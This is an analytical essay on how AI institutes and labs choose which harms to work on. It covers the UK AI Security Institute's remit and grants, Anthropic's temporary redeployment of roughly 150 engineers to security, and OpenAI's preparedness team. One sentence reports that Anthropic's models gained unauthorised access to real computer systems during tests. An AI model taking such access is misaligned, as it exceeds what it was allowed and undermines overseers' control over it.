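In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The government kept fraud as a focus but left out discrimination, although both are happening now, so it did not simply choose future catastrophes over present harms. In our foundation's dispute, the institute would be an ally to the board member who wants to protect people's savings, but not to the speakers of a minority language whom a hiring tool treats unfairly.

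The stated reason was the seriousness of the risks, which sounds like a judgement about expected harm. But judging seriousness by whether a harm threatens security is a political choice. A biased hiring tool could deny a million people a fair chance at a job without becoming a security problem. The decision may also reflect a division of labour, since Britain has separate regulators for equality and data protection. Leaving bias to those regulators makes sense if they have people who can test AI models. If they don't, the country's main group of public AI testers has stopped focusing on a harm that nobody else is equipped to measure.

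The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives some idea of its priorities since then. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on four security challenges. The institute mentions cyberattacks and other misuse, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and failures that could disrupt financial markets, health care or energy supplies. An earlier programme, now closed to applicants, selected 20 projects on how society can withstand AI risks in such systems.

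Applicants to the Challenge Fund have to propose work that fits the institute's remit and would not happen without its money. The remit determines which harms are eligible. A project on biased hiring might easily meet the second requirement, because so few others would pay for it, and still fall outside the remit.

### Anthropic's temporary change of staff

Lists of domains show what an organisation intends to cover, but evidence that it has moved staff is rarer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one case. The company started moving people in early April, before it disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

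Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and its staff were using many AI agents that older security methods could not properly monitor. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

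If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, they contributed about 29 years of work. No foundation could have hired and trained that many people so quickly. Anthropic could act quickly because the engineers already worked there and had skills close to those the new work required. They restricted access to systems that hold models and customer data, retired old infrastructure, and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. They could not have retrained as virologists by June. Shared capacity is therefore easier to expand for some harms than for others, and an organisation facing a sudden shortage may do most about the harms its existing staff can work on.

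In this example, Anthropic also expanded a safety effort mainly by diverting effort from products, so it did not have to take those 150 engineers from a fraud team or a biology team. A board that treats its number of safety staff as fixed would have overlooked this option. The expansion may still have delayed other safety work, since Anthropic says the effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary, and does not say which research it delayed.

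Tighter access makes it harder to steal a model, which could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, and it also protects customers' privacy. Because Anthropic was strengthening a defence against several harms at once, the case is a poor guide to how it compares one harm with another. It doesn't show, for example, how much fraud Anthropic would accept to prevent a given amount of biological risk.

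Anthropic's exit criteria resemble the better kind of floor, which requires a level of protection instead of a number of teams. They let engineers return once the job was done, but such criteria cover only the problems that somebody has thought of. Anthropic moved many staff to security, but it admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations run, and that it usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

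### Lists of harms and the effort behind them

Anthropic's figure of 150 engineers is unusually specific but hard to interpret, because the company does not say how many engineers it employed, how many moved to each of the three areas, or how many already worked in them. Outsiders can see that Anthropic made a large temporary change, but they can't calculate what share of its effort went to any domain before or after it.

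Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. OpenAI's published framework was the same before and after the reported change, so readers could not tell from it whether the team still existed.

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks differ in their policies on persuasion, but that difference doesn't measure how much effort each company puts into the problem. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the people who investigate influence operations may have carried on as before, in which case the change had little effect. Google may have hired a dozen researchers for its new threshold or asked two existing ones to run another test.

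Developers could make their choices much easier to judge by publishing, for each major release, how many weeks of staff time and how much computing power they used to test for each danger. The figures would be imperfect, because one test can cover several dangers and the time spent on a danger doesn't show how much harm was averted. But a funder could see which dangers get only a few days of work and ask whether ten more evaluators would find anything new.
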